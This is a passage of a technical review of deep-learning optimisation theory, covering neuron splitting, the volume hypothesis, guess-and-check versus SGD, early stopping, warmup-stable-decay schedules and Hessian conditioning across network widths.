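Splitting one neuron into two copies adds two directions without curvature. Shifting outgoing weight from one copy to the other leaves the loss at zero. Moving the incoming weights apart in the right proportion raises the loss only as the fourth power of the distance, so the low-loss region has a width of about (ε/C)^(1/4) in that direction, where C is an upper bound on the fourth-order coefficient. Combining these factors gives

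Pₙ₊₁/Pₙ ≥ 0.156 · S · (n + 1)² · ((n + 1)/n)ⁿ · (ε/C)^(1/4)

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights. With S = 1 and (ε/C)^(1/4) = 0.01, the bound is about 0.49 at n = 10 and 1.8 at n = 20. It first exceeds 1 at n = 15. Sareen and colleagues conclude that extra width makes global minima easier to reach once a network is wide enough.

That conclusion does not follow for a fixed function. In the derivation, n is the width of a base network without flat directions. Adding a neuron gives the Hessian two zero eigenvalues, so the calculation cannot be repeated for the next neuron. Going from n = 10 to n = 20 in the formula therefore means switching to a different function that needs twenty neurons, for which Pₙ is about 10⁻¹³⁰ under the same assumptions.

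The starting range causes another problem. The proof requires every weight of the base network to be at most 1/√(n + 1) in size, but splitting after the activation doesn't shrink the incoming weights. If a function needs an incoming weight of 0.5, its split copies lie outside the starting range in any network wider than four neurons.

The bound also depends on the tolerance ε. Making ε 100 million times smaller divides the bound by 100, so the value of 1.8 at n = 20 becomes 0.018. A value below 1 does not prove that the chance falls, because the bound includes only minima that come from splitting one neuron.

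A probability of 10⁻⁶⁸ cannot explain why training succeeds. Networks that train well from most starting points do so because their global minima have a large basin of attraction, even if the low-loss region is very small.

### Why simple functions can fill more space

The same formulas better support a different claim, that simpler functions have more low-loss volume. In a network of 11 neurons, the low-loss volume for a function that needs only 10 neurons shrinks like ε^10.25, while the volume for a function that needs all 11 shrinks like ε^11. At ε = 10⁻⁸, leaving constants aside, the simpler function has a million times as much volume. Sareen and colleagues argue more generally that fitting noise takes more neurons than fitting the underlying rule, so the rule has a larger family of symmetric copies.

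A short calculation shows how volume can produce generalisation. Guess and check is a procedure that draws random weights until a network fits every training example. Suppose random weights compute the true rule with probability p. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction q of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance that guess and check returns such a network is therefore at most

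(1 − q)ᴺ / p

If p = 10⁻²⁰ and q = 0.1, the bound is uninformative at 400 examples but about 0.1% at 500. Networks that compute the true rule can be extremely rare among random networks and still outnumber the bad networks that fit the examples, because each new example eliminates a share of the bad ones.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe related arguments from earlier work. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this bias towards simple functions, not as a separate explanation. Whether a network generalises depends on the true rule as well as the training set, so no architecture gives more volume to generalising networks for every possible rule.

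### Random guessing on small tasks

Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by replacing SGD with guess and check, and with a gradient-free search method. On small training sets, both reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Earlier, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had reported that an image classifier generalised far better than a linear model when trained with each of 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods. These results suggest that the optimizer matters less than the architecture.

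Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the near tie between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 examples. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new digits, while guess and check averaged 82.8%. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

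A network with large starting weights produces large outputs. As soon as it classifies every example correctly, its cross-entropy loss and gradients become tiny, and SGD nearly stops with some examples still close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer of these ReLU networks by a positive constant does not change which class they predict.

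Volume could still explain much of SGD's accuracy. Guessing between two classes gives about 50%. Random networks that fit the training data scored about 33 points above that, compared with 46 for SGD from a good initialization. But few of the random networks were as good as SGD's, so SGD was not just reaching the kind of solution that fills the most space.

Widening the networks improved accuracy with SGD but left it mostly unchanged with guess and check, which suggests that the gain comes from the optimizer. Greater depth lowered accuracy by similar amounts with both methods, which suggests that the architecture causes the drop. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and their training sets had at most a few dozen examples.

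### Width and depth in matrix factorization

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simpler model, guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from measurements of a few linear combinations of its entries. A network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation between them, and it generalises if it gets the unmeasured combinations right.

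The theorem on width covers activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh or no activation. As width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a random network and ignoring the data. Each entry of the product is a sum over hidden neurons. With very many neurons, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured combinations give no information about the unmeasured ones. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width.

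By contrast, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent approximately recovers the matrix, with a probability that rises with width. The theorem applies to two layers without an activation, given suitable measurements and very small random starting weights. In this model, gradient descent finds the good solutions even though they fill a negligible share of the fitting set.

Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied together, the largest singular value of the product becomes much larger than the others. If each layer multiplies the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest by 0.8, that ratio is about 1% after 20 layers. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved that when the true matrix also has rank one, the probability that guess and check generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/depth.

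The theorem on depth requires linear networks and an extra normalisation of the random weights, and it uses a target that matches what deep random networks already produce. Experiments with rank-one 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements showed both trends, including for leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers. Gradient descent generalised less well with leaky ReLU than with the other activations.

### Counting fitting networks on larger training sets

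Guess and check soon becomes impossible as the data grow. Random labels for 30 images from ten classes are all correct with probability 10⁻³⁰, and for 600 images with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Physicists face a similar problem when they count rare states of a material, and researchers have borrowed their methods. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that separates points on spirals. Among networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

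In this work, entropy is the logarithm of volume. Entao Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several tasks in *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability*. They found that high-entropy networks generally did better on new data than those that SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrow networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, it disappeared in one of the examples once the network was wide enough.

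Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflict with Peleg and Hein came from the size of the training sets, so they studied sizes in between. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, each either 1 or −1. To estimate how many of the 2^75,958 possible networks have a given training and test accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the two accuracies of the new network.
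2. Move to the new network with a probability that is higher if the current estimate says its accuracies are rare.
3. Raise the estimate for whichever pair of accuracies the walk now occupies, so that it drifts towards pairs it has visited less.
4. When the visits are spread almost evenly, repeat with smaller increases.

Among networks with no training errors, the most common test accuracy is almost exactly what random sampling would give. The table shows how many percentage points higher full-batch gradient-based training with Adam scored.

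| Data set and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST digits, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST digits, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Gradient descent's lead over random sampling shrank in every row between 30 and 600 examples, although for the deeper network on MNIST it grew again after 300. Part of the decline may be only because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST for the other two networks,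 so by this measure random sampling narrowed the gap only on Fashion-MNIST.

Minibatch noise does not explain the lead. SGD scored below full-batch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

In these experiments, random sampling usually did slightly better as width increased, whereas Peleg and Hein found little change and Alexander and colleagues proved that it does worse in their model. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and data. Differences in training-set size may explain much of the conflict in the earlier evidence, but Pakman and colleagues used networks with binary weights and at most 600 training examples.

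Even when generalising networks occupy most of the volume, gradient descent may not reach them quickly. In grokking, a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that generalising networks have an especially large entropy advantage in this setting, but gradient-based optimisers get trapped at minima that do not generalise. It compares this to a liquid that cools too fast to crystallise.

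### Measuring the room around one network

For networks of realistic size, researchers measure the low-loss region around a single trained network instead. Scherlis and Belrose start from a method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They pick a random direction u and move away from the trained weights until the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. If r(u) is the distance travelled and n the number of parameters, then

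volume = (volume of the unit ball) × (average of r(u)ⁿ)

The measured region includes only points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the limit. Scherlis and Belrose usually set this limit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's predictions have shifted, rather than by the loss. A network can have low loss and still behave differently from the trained one, so their regions are smaller than ordinary low-loss regions.

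The average is hard to estimate because a few rare directions dominate it. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends a distance of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half has 10⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of the unit ball. A typical random direction reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.41, which gives an estimate of only 10¹⁴⁸, and averaging over a few thousand directions barely improves it.

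Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample long directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. The method is unlikely to overestimate by much, since the chance of being too high by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. They also weight the region by the distribution of starting weights, because some parameters, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank, can change without limit.

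For Pythia 31M, a small language model, random starting weights would land in the region with an estimated probability of one in 10^360,000,000. The region shrank as training went on. It is not known how close such estimates are to the truth.

They also trained an image classifier with a penalty that pushed it to do badly on a separate "poison" set while still fitting the ordinary training data. By the end of training, the poisoned network's region was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But its region was larger for much of training, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

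This comparison covers only the volume around two trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points that lead to each network, which would test the hypothesis directly.

### Poisoned minima and growing data sets

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used the simpler estimator with 500 random directions and counted points with a training loss below 0.1. They poisoned networks by adding mislabelled images to a correctly labelled training set, then measured the region using only the correct images. On digits and CIFAR-10, poisoned minima were almost always smaller, even when the mislabelled images were only about 3% of the original set. The few exceptions came from lightly poisoned networks on CIFAR-10.

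A simple network trained on 60 digits reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 digits. When loss was measured on those 60 alone, the better network's minimum had a smaller low-loss region around it, and random perturbations raised its loss sooner. The difference in volume helps explain why training on 60 digits never finds the better solution, but here the larger and flatter minimum generalises worse.

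Adding data shrinks nearly every region, and the regions of networks that fail on the new examples vanish first. A minimum that was comparatively small can then become the largest one left. On digits, the longest distance in any sampled direction fell by about a third for each tenfold increase in data, which reduces the volume enormously in thousands of dimensions.

The pattern did not always hold in classifying points on a spiral or in modular arithmetic, where training on larger samples sometimes found minima with less volume than others fitting the same data. Fan and colleagues suggest that the small minima may be so numerous that their total volume is larger. This is possible, but they did not count them, and without a count the volume hypothesis is consistent with training reaching either large or small minima.

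In modular arithmetic, where grokking occurs, the region around the network also shrank steadily as test accuracy rose. This is compatible with the large entropy advantage of generalising networks, because entropy measures the total volume of all such networks, while Fan and colleagues measured the volume of the region around one of them.

### Volume does not determine conditioning

Even if training favoured large regions, that alone would not make it favour well-conditioned minima. The volume of a low-loss ellipsoid depends on the product of the curvatures, so a minimum with very uneven curvatures can fill as much space as one with equal curvatures.

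Volume can favour uneven splits of a neuron over even ones. Suppose a neuron with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and a smooth activation is split into two copies, which take positive shares α and 1 − α of the outgoing weight. If the copies' incoming weights move a small distance d apart while their weighted average stays fixed, the output changes in proportion to α(1 − α)d². For a small loss tolerance, d can therefore vary over a width proportional to 1/√(α(1 − α)), which is smallest for an even split.

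This extra room more than offsets the larger pseudo-determinant of uneven splits. In about 41% of the low-loss volume, one copy carries less than a tenth of the outgoing weight, compared with 20% if all shares were equally common. Both shares are between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 13% of the volume. Sareen and colleagues' bound does not capture this difference because it uses the same constant C for every share. For two copies, the even split has the lowest trace, but random weights that land near this family of minima are more likely to be near an uneven split.

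## Does training need to reach a minimum at all?

Training can reach a low loss well before it reaches a minimum. Sareen and colleagues rely on this when they claim, without proof, that "early stopping within a well-conditioned basin suffices". Whether they are right depends on how much loss remains in the low-curvature directions, which gradient descent fits last.

### How far each direction gets

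On a quadratic loss, the earlier error factor of 1 − ηa per step means that an error of x₀ along an axis with curvature a becomes

x₀(1 − ηa)ᵗ

after t steps, and it contributes half of a times its square to the loss. For small ηa, the factor (1 − ηa)ᵗ is close to exp(−ηat), so gradient descent has hardly touched any direction whose curvature is far below 1/(ηt).

Take curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001, a starting error of 1 along each axis and a step size of 0.1:

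| Curvature | Error after 100 steps | Loss at the start | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.5 | less than 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.00049 |

The total loss has fallen by 99.99%, but the third parameter has covered only 1% of its distance to the minimum. Cutting that parameter's error a hundredfold would take about 46,000 steps.

Low curvature makes a direction slow, but it also makes an error there cheap. If the step size is at most 1 divided by the sharpness, the loss left along one axis is at most ½ax₀²exp(−2ηat). This is largest when a = 1/(2ηt), so the total loss after t steps is at most

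‖x₀‖²/(4eηt)

where ‖x₀‖ is the starting distance to the minimum and e is about 2.718. The bound does not contain the condition number. If the minimum is close enough, stopping early can be harmless even when the curvatures are very uneven.

Stopping before a minimum does harm when the slow directions contribute a lot of loss. If the error in the third direction starts at 100 instead of 1, that direction contributes a loss of 5 at the start and 4.9 after 100 steps. Ten thousand directions, each with curvature 0.001 and a starting error of 1, contribute the same total loss.

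New data can also greatly increase the loss from an error that added little in training. Suppose the model is linear and each curvature is the mean square of one input. If the third input has a mean square of 0.001 in training but 1 in later use, the unfitted weight adds 0.00049 to the training loss and 0.49 to the loss in later use.

### The smallest eigenvalues govern late progress

Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, studied two-layer students that start close to the weights of a teacher of the same size. Averaged over random starting errors with variance σ₀², the loss under gradient flow is approximately

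L(t) = ½σ₀² Σᵢ λᵢ exp(−2λᵢt)

where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues at the teacher's weights. The terms with large eigenvalues vanish first, and eventually the smallest nonzero one sets the pace. In a simulated linear network, the loss fell quickly at first and then followed the exponential for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

Linear networks are a mild case because their nonzero eigenvalues do not cluster near zero. With a quadratic activation or the S-shaped error function, Couto and colleagues found a large cluster near zero, which moved closer to zero as the network grew. With the error function, no eigenvalue was exactly zero, so the slow directions in those networks were not symmetries of the loss, and errors along them still increased it.

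A language model shows a similar spread. Meterez and colleagues estimated how much of the loss remaining at the end of training lay along each eigenvector of the part of the Hessian that depends on first derivatives of the output. When they ranked these directions from highest to lowest curvature, the amount of loss fell very slowly with rank. Their fitted power-law exponents of 0.1 to 0.2 imply that a direction a hundred times further down the ranking held roughly half as much loss. Because there are far more low-curvature directions, together they held most of the remaining loss.

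This loss could come from gradient noise, which keeps parameters away from the minimum, rather than from errors that training has yet to fit. Meterez and colleagues favour this explanation. In nearly all their well-tuned runs, the gap between the loss and a shared limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of training. Their theory predicts this rate when noise dominates and the final weights are a running average.

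Their experiments also support using a quadratic approximation late in training. An approximation made 80% of the way through training or later predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at least another 5% of the full training budget, whereas one made at the 10% point failed almost at once.

### When the minimum is at infinity

With cross-entropy, there may be no minimum to reach. For example, the loss exp(−w), with a single weight w, closely matches two-class cross-entropy on one correctly classified example when w is large. Increasing w always lowers this loss, so no finite w minimizes it. Gradient flow from w = 0 gives w = log(1 + t) and a loss of 1/(1 + t), so at t = 1,000,000 the weight is about 13.8 and still growing.

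The curvature here equals the loss, so the sharpness also tends to zero. The squared gradient equals the squared loss, which violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and explains why the loss does not fall exponentially.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version for linear classifiers. Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right, which is always possible when the examples' inputs are linearly independent. On such data, with a small enough step size and any starting point, the weights grow like log t and the loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The direction of the weight vector approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the class boundary to the closest examples.

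This direction converges far more slowly than the loss. For almost all data sets, its distance from the limit after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why more training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors, even while its loss on held-out data rises. Their theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted setting where a single layer is trained, and Adam can lead to a different direction.

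### Weights that keep moving while the loss is steady

Large networks also keep moving when their loss has levelled off at a value well above zero. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a 101-layer image classifier on ImageNet, cutting the step size tenfold every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch period the loss levelled off, but the length of the full gradient stayed roughly the same. In a 300-epoch run with a constant step size of 0.01, training made no clear progress after about 50 epochs, and the gradient did not approach zero.

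Smaller steps led to larger gradients, so large steps alone do not explain the result. The language model Transformer-XL behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient could reach zero. Zhang and colleagues associate the persistent gradients with harder tasks, where the network does not fit all its training data.

Zhang and colleagues use the loss 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose curvature never exceeds 100, to illustrate one way the average loss could level off without the weights settling. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.01. At 0.04, which is above the stability limit of 0.02, it eventually cycles among a few points. The loss differs from step to step, but its average over the cycle is constant. They also proved under broad conditions that the change in a network's time-averaged loss tends to zero. The theorem does not determine how low that average is.

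Minibatch noise can have the same effect without any instability. On the loss ½ax², suppose each gradient contains independent noise with variance σ². A step shrinks the mean of x² by a fraction of about 2ηa and adds η²σ². The two effects balance when the average loss is about

ησ²/4

for small ηa, whatever the curvature. The weight keeps moving, and only a smaller step size or less noise lowers this floor.

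### How language-model training ends

Language-model training often ends with a planned reduction in step size. Under a warmup–stable–decay schedule, the step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly. *MiniLingua* (2025) trained a model for European languages with one step-size reduction during the long middle phase and a linear decay to zero over the last 10% of 715,000 steps.

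The loss usually drops sharply during the final phase, when the step size shrinks. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this by describing the loss as a "river valley" with steep walls and a slowly falling floor. Noise bounces the parameters between the walls while they drift along the floor. Wen, Li and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, progress along the floor depends on the sum of all the step sizes so far, while the extra loss from the walls is proportional to the current step size.

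The loss ½x² − 0.01y is a simple valley of this kind, with walls along x and a floor that falls forever along y. Starting from the origin, with noise of variance 1 in the x direction only, the average losses are:

| Step size | From the walls | From the floor, 1,000 steps | From the floor, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.026 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | −0.001 | −0.01 |

The smaller step size gives the lower total loss after 1,000 steps, but the larger one gives a much lower loss after 10,000. If the step size then falls from 0.1 to 0.01 for another 500 steps, the loss drops by about 0.024. Movement along the floor accounts for only 0.0005 of this, and the rest comes from the oscillations between the walls getting smaller.

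Wen and colleagues tested the valley picture on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model. They measured the loss along the straight line between the weights after 20 billion tokens and the weights after 25 billion. With a constant step size, the loss was lower between the two points than at either end, as on a line across a valley. When the step size decayed over those 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first point to the second. The proof for noisy training covers a narrower case than this test, because it assumes that the valley floor is straight and has no noise along it.

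The flat directions of the loss can matter more than their low curvature suggests. Wen and colleagues built a toy language in which a model learns the names of people in different cities. At the minimum, the total curvature for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. If 99% of residents share one name and the rest share another, this is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for two equally common names, so the nearly certain facts lie in the flatter directions. In their experiments, the model learned these facts while the learning rate was constant and learned the uncertain ones better while it decayed.

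Later work supports parts of this account:

- *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss improved much faster as soon as the step size began to decay. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the step size gradually throughout training, improvement slowed towards the end.
- *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) found a similar valley in a model that is not a transformer.
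- *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) attributes part of momentum's benefit to the larger step sizes it allows, which speed up movement along the floor.

A sharp drop in loss is not enough to confirm this account, because the drop may have another cause. *MiniLingua* attributes its drop to the high-quality text added to the training data in the same phase.

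Increasing the batch size also reduces the noise. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters. After an early phase in which sharpness fell, smaller batches led to wider regions of the loss landscape and larger batches to deeper ones. In their theory, the noise depends on the step size divided by the batch size, so increasing the batch size late in training should work much like lowering the step size.

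The lower loss may come with higher sharpness. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the Hessian's trace rose as the step size decayed in a model with a billion parameters. Models trained without decay performed better after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Across schedules, the correlation between the trace and performance after fine-tuning was −0.71.

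*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found no such rise in a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 2,000 more steps. Sharpness was similar with and without decay. This is weak evidence against the effect because the run was short and used different data from the original training.

### When stopping early gives a better result

If the training labels are noisy, the minimum itself may be a poor target. For example, a linear regression could have the same curvatures as before (10, 1 and 0.001), with 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and true weights all equal to 1. The noise shifts the minimum along each axis by a random amount with variance 1/(100a), where a is the curvature along that axis. For the third weight this variance is 10, so the fitted value is typically off by about 3, while leaving the weight at zero would give an error of only 1.

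Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent has fitted the first two weights after about 950 steps but has moved the third only 9% of the way to its minimum. Stopping there reduces the third weight's mean squared error from 10, its value at the minimum, to 0.91. On new inputs like those in training, the average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise falls from 0.03 to 0.021. Early stopping helps here because it barely fits the direction that noise distorts most.

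Earlier proofs show that in linear regression with more parameters than examples, early-stopped gradient descent can approach the best possible error as the data grow, even in cases where fitting the noise exactly keeps the error above that level. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar advantage for linear classifiers with noisy labels and cites a related result for shallow networks in the lazy regime.

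Training can make a classifier overconfident. Suppose the correct label for some input is 1 with probability ¾. The best score for label 1 is log 3, which gives an average cross-entropy of 0.56 on new examples. If training pushes the score to 20, the classifier is almost certain of label 1 and its average loss is 5. On separable data the weights grow without limit, so the overconfidence keeps getting worse.

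Wu and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and labels drawn from a logistic model, with more input dimensions than examples. In this setting, if gradient descent runs indefinitely, the model's expected loss grows to infinity and its predicted probabilities stay wrong. If training stops at a suitable time, both approach the best possible values as the number of examples n grows.

Early stopping can also reduce classification errors. For a class of classification problems with sparse true weights, Wu and colleagues proved that every classifier that fits all the noisy labels has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(log n). Halving that bound requires going from 1,000 examples to a trillion. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. Training longer, as Soudry and colleagues argued for, can still help when labels contain little noise,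 because it can increase the margin.

The stopping time in these theorems depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the proofs apply to a perfectly tuned stopping time and do not give a usable rule. They also explain the benefit without relying on good conditioning. Stopping after t steps resembles adding a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² with λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss, with small enough steps from zero, the early-stopped and penalized solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees.

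### What must hold before stopping early is enough

If the condition number k is small, training progresses at a similar rate in every curved direction, and Sareen and colleagues' claim is nearly true by definition. However, their theorem mainly controls the average-case ratio, which can be small even when one direction is slow. With 99 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0.001, that ratio is only 1.06, but k is 1,000.

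The optimizer must also have entered a well-conditioned region, and a low loss does not show that it has. In the two-pair network, the loss in the earlier run that ends at the minimum with k of about 50 falls below any positive threshold along the way.

Finally, the target loss must be higher than the loss that the slow directions contribute. Sareen and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.005 for image networks copying a teacher and 0.00005 for simpler networks doing the same. In the example with curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001, gradient descent reaches 0.005 in 23 steps. Reaching 0.00005 takes about 11,500 steps, because the slowest direction alone contributes 0.0005 at the start.

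## Do wider networks end training at better-conditioned points?

In direct measurements so far, wider networks end training with more even curvature in their steepest directions. These measurements mostly leave out the shallowest directions. Neuron splitting is one of several possible causes of the more even curvature.

### Curvature at the end of training

Sareen and colleagues trained networks of increasing width and estimated each network's Hessian at the end of training. Most were student networks trained to match a fixed teacher network. The simplest were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have only fully connected layers, and these used ReLU or sigmoid neurons. Every experiment used three random seeds.

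| Networks and task | Widths | Optimizer | Loss at which training stopped | Eigenvalues computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs copying an MLP | 1 to 16 times the teacher's | SGD, Adam | 0.00005 | 100 |
| MLPs predicting Californian house prices | 16 to 128 neurons | SGD, Adam | 0.00005 | 100 |
| Convolutional networks copying an image classifier | 32 to 256 channels | Adam | 0.005 | 100 |
| Convolutional networks learning CIFAR-10 labels | 32 to 256 channels | Adam | 0.4 | 100 |
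| Transformers copying a transformer | 32 to 128 dimensions | Adam | no threshold | 50 |

As the MLP students got wider, their condition number k, sharpness, average-case ratio and number of steps to convergence all improved steadily under both optimizers. Conditioning improved with width at one, two and three hidden layers, and depth had no clear effect. Conditioning also improved with width in the other four experiments, including the two without a teacher.

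Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, deleted the smallest weights in each layer of a 20-layer image classifier before training it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Sparser networks trained more slowly, and the part of their Hessian that depends on first derivatives of the output had a higher condition number. This also suggests that wider networks are better conditioned, but only indirectly, because deleting scattered weights is not the same as removing whole neurons.

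### The average student and the best of fifty

In a separate experiment, Sareen and colleagues trained 50 students for each teacher, over five seeds, and found a small gap between the students' average conditioning and that of the best student. They take this as a sign that the existence of well-conditioned minima helps training in practice.

The small gap shows that conditioning depends little on the random start. It does not show that training finds the best-conditioned minima that exist, because even the best of the 50 students was reached by training. If every run missed the best minima by the same margin, the gap would also be small. A set of 50 students can also miss rare outcomes. If 1% of starts led to a much better minimum, the set would include no such start 60% of the time.

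A more informative comparison would be between a trained student's k and the lowest k among networks that compute the same function, which can be searched by merging, splitting and rescaling the student's neurons. The difference would measure how much better conditioned the student could be without changing its function.

### The eigenvalues that the estimates miss

The condition number depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which is the hardest to measure. Trained networks typically have a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger outliers. Arjevani traces this observation to work by LeCun and colleagues in 1998 and Sagun and colleagues in 2016 and 2018, who found about as many outliers as classes. Ghorbani and colleagues reported similar spectra in many architectures in 2019. The cluster persists even with far more examples than parameters, and some of the eigenvalues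 near zero are still positive.

Sareen and colleagues used the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by a sequence of vectors without storing the whole matrix. It finds large, isolated eigenvalues quickly but has trouble separating those in a dense cluster near zero. They computed only the leading 50 or 100 eigenvalues and set those below a small threshold to zero, so the reported k describes the leading part of the spectrum.

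Computing only a fixed number of the largest eigenvalues can make wider networks look better conditioned than they are. For example, a ReLU student with eight inputs, eight outputs and no biases can have up to 120 positive eigenvalues at width 8 and 960 at width 64, after allowing for the rescaling symmetry. If both students have the maximum number, and the eigenvalues fall from 1 to 0.0001 in equal ratios, then k, the ratio of the largest to the smallest, is 10,000 in both. But the ratio of the largest to the hundredth largest is about 2,100 in the narrow student and 2.6 in the wide one.

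The measured spectra are less even than this. In a student of width 64 with a teacher of width 8, a few leading eigenvalues held most of the curvature and the vast majority were near zero. The threshold matters more for such spectra. For example, with a threshold of 0.0001, curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.0002 give k = 5,000. Dividing all three by four leaves the true k unchanged, but the smallest curvature now counts as zero, so the measured k drops to 10. Lowering all the curvatures together can therefore look like better conditioning.

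The house-price experiment avoids part of this problem. With 200 examples and one output, the Hessian at zero loss has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues at any width, so the leading 100 cover at least half of them. The improvement there is better evidence that the leading half of the spectrum really changes, although the experiment still doesn't measure the shallowest directions.

These limits get worse as models grow. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, discussed below, stops at moderate model sizes because estimating Hessians takes so much compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute, and applies it to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It stands in for the largest eigenvalue but does not help estimate the smallest, so k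 remains unknown for such models.

### Comparing networks that stopped at different points

The loss thresholds also complicate the comparison. A student with a loss of 0.00005 is close to a minimum but not at one, so the splitting formula holds only approximately.

Some students may also stop before they reach the threshold. The MLP runs with Adam were limited to 5,000 steps, so a student that got stuck would reach that limit with a higher loss. This is more likely for narrow students, since extra neurons remove many spurious minima. If k is averaged over all runs, wide students that have learned the teacher's function could be compared with narrow ones that have not. The difference in k would then partly reflect how often training succeeded rather than how well conditioned the successful minima were.

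Fewer steps to convergence are not independent evidence of a lower condition number k, because the step count includes early training, far from any minimum. Under Adam, the count also depends on the preconditioned curvature, which k does not measure.

### Does sharpness stay constant across widths?

Other experiments, which used maximal update parameterization (μP), found that sharpness hardly changes with width. This seems to contradict Sareen and colleagues' results. μP is a set of rules for scaling the initial weights and the step size so that a network's features change at a similar rate at every width. Sareen and colleagues used μP for their MLPs and a standard parameterization for the other networks.

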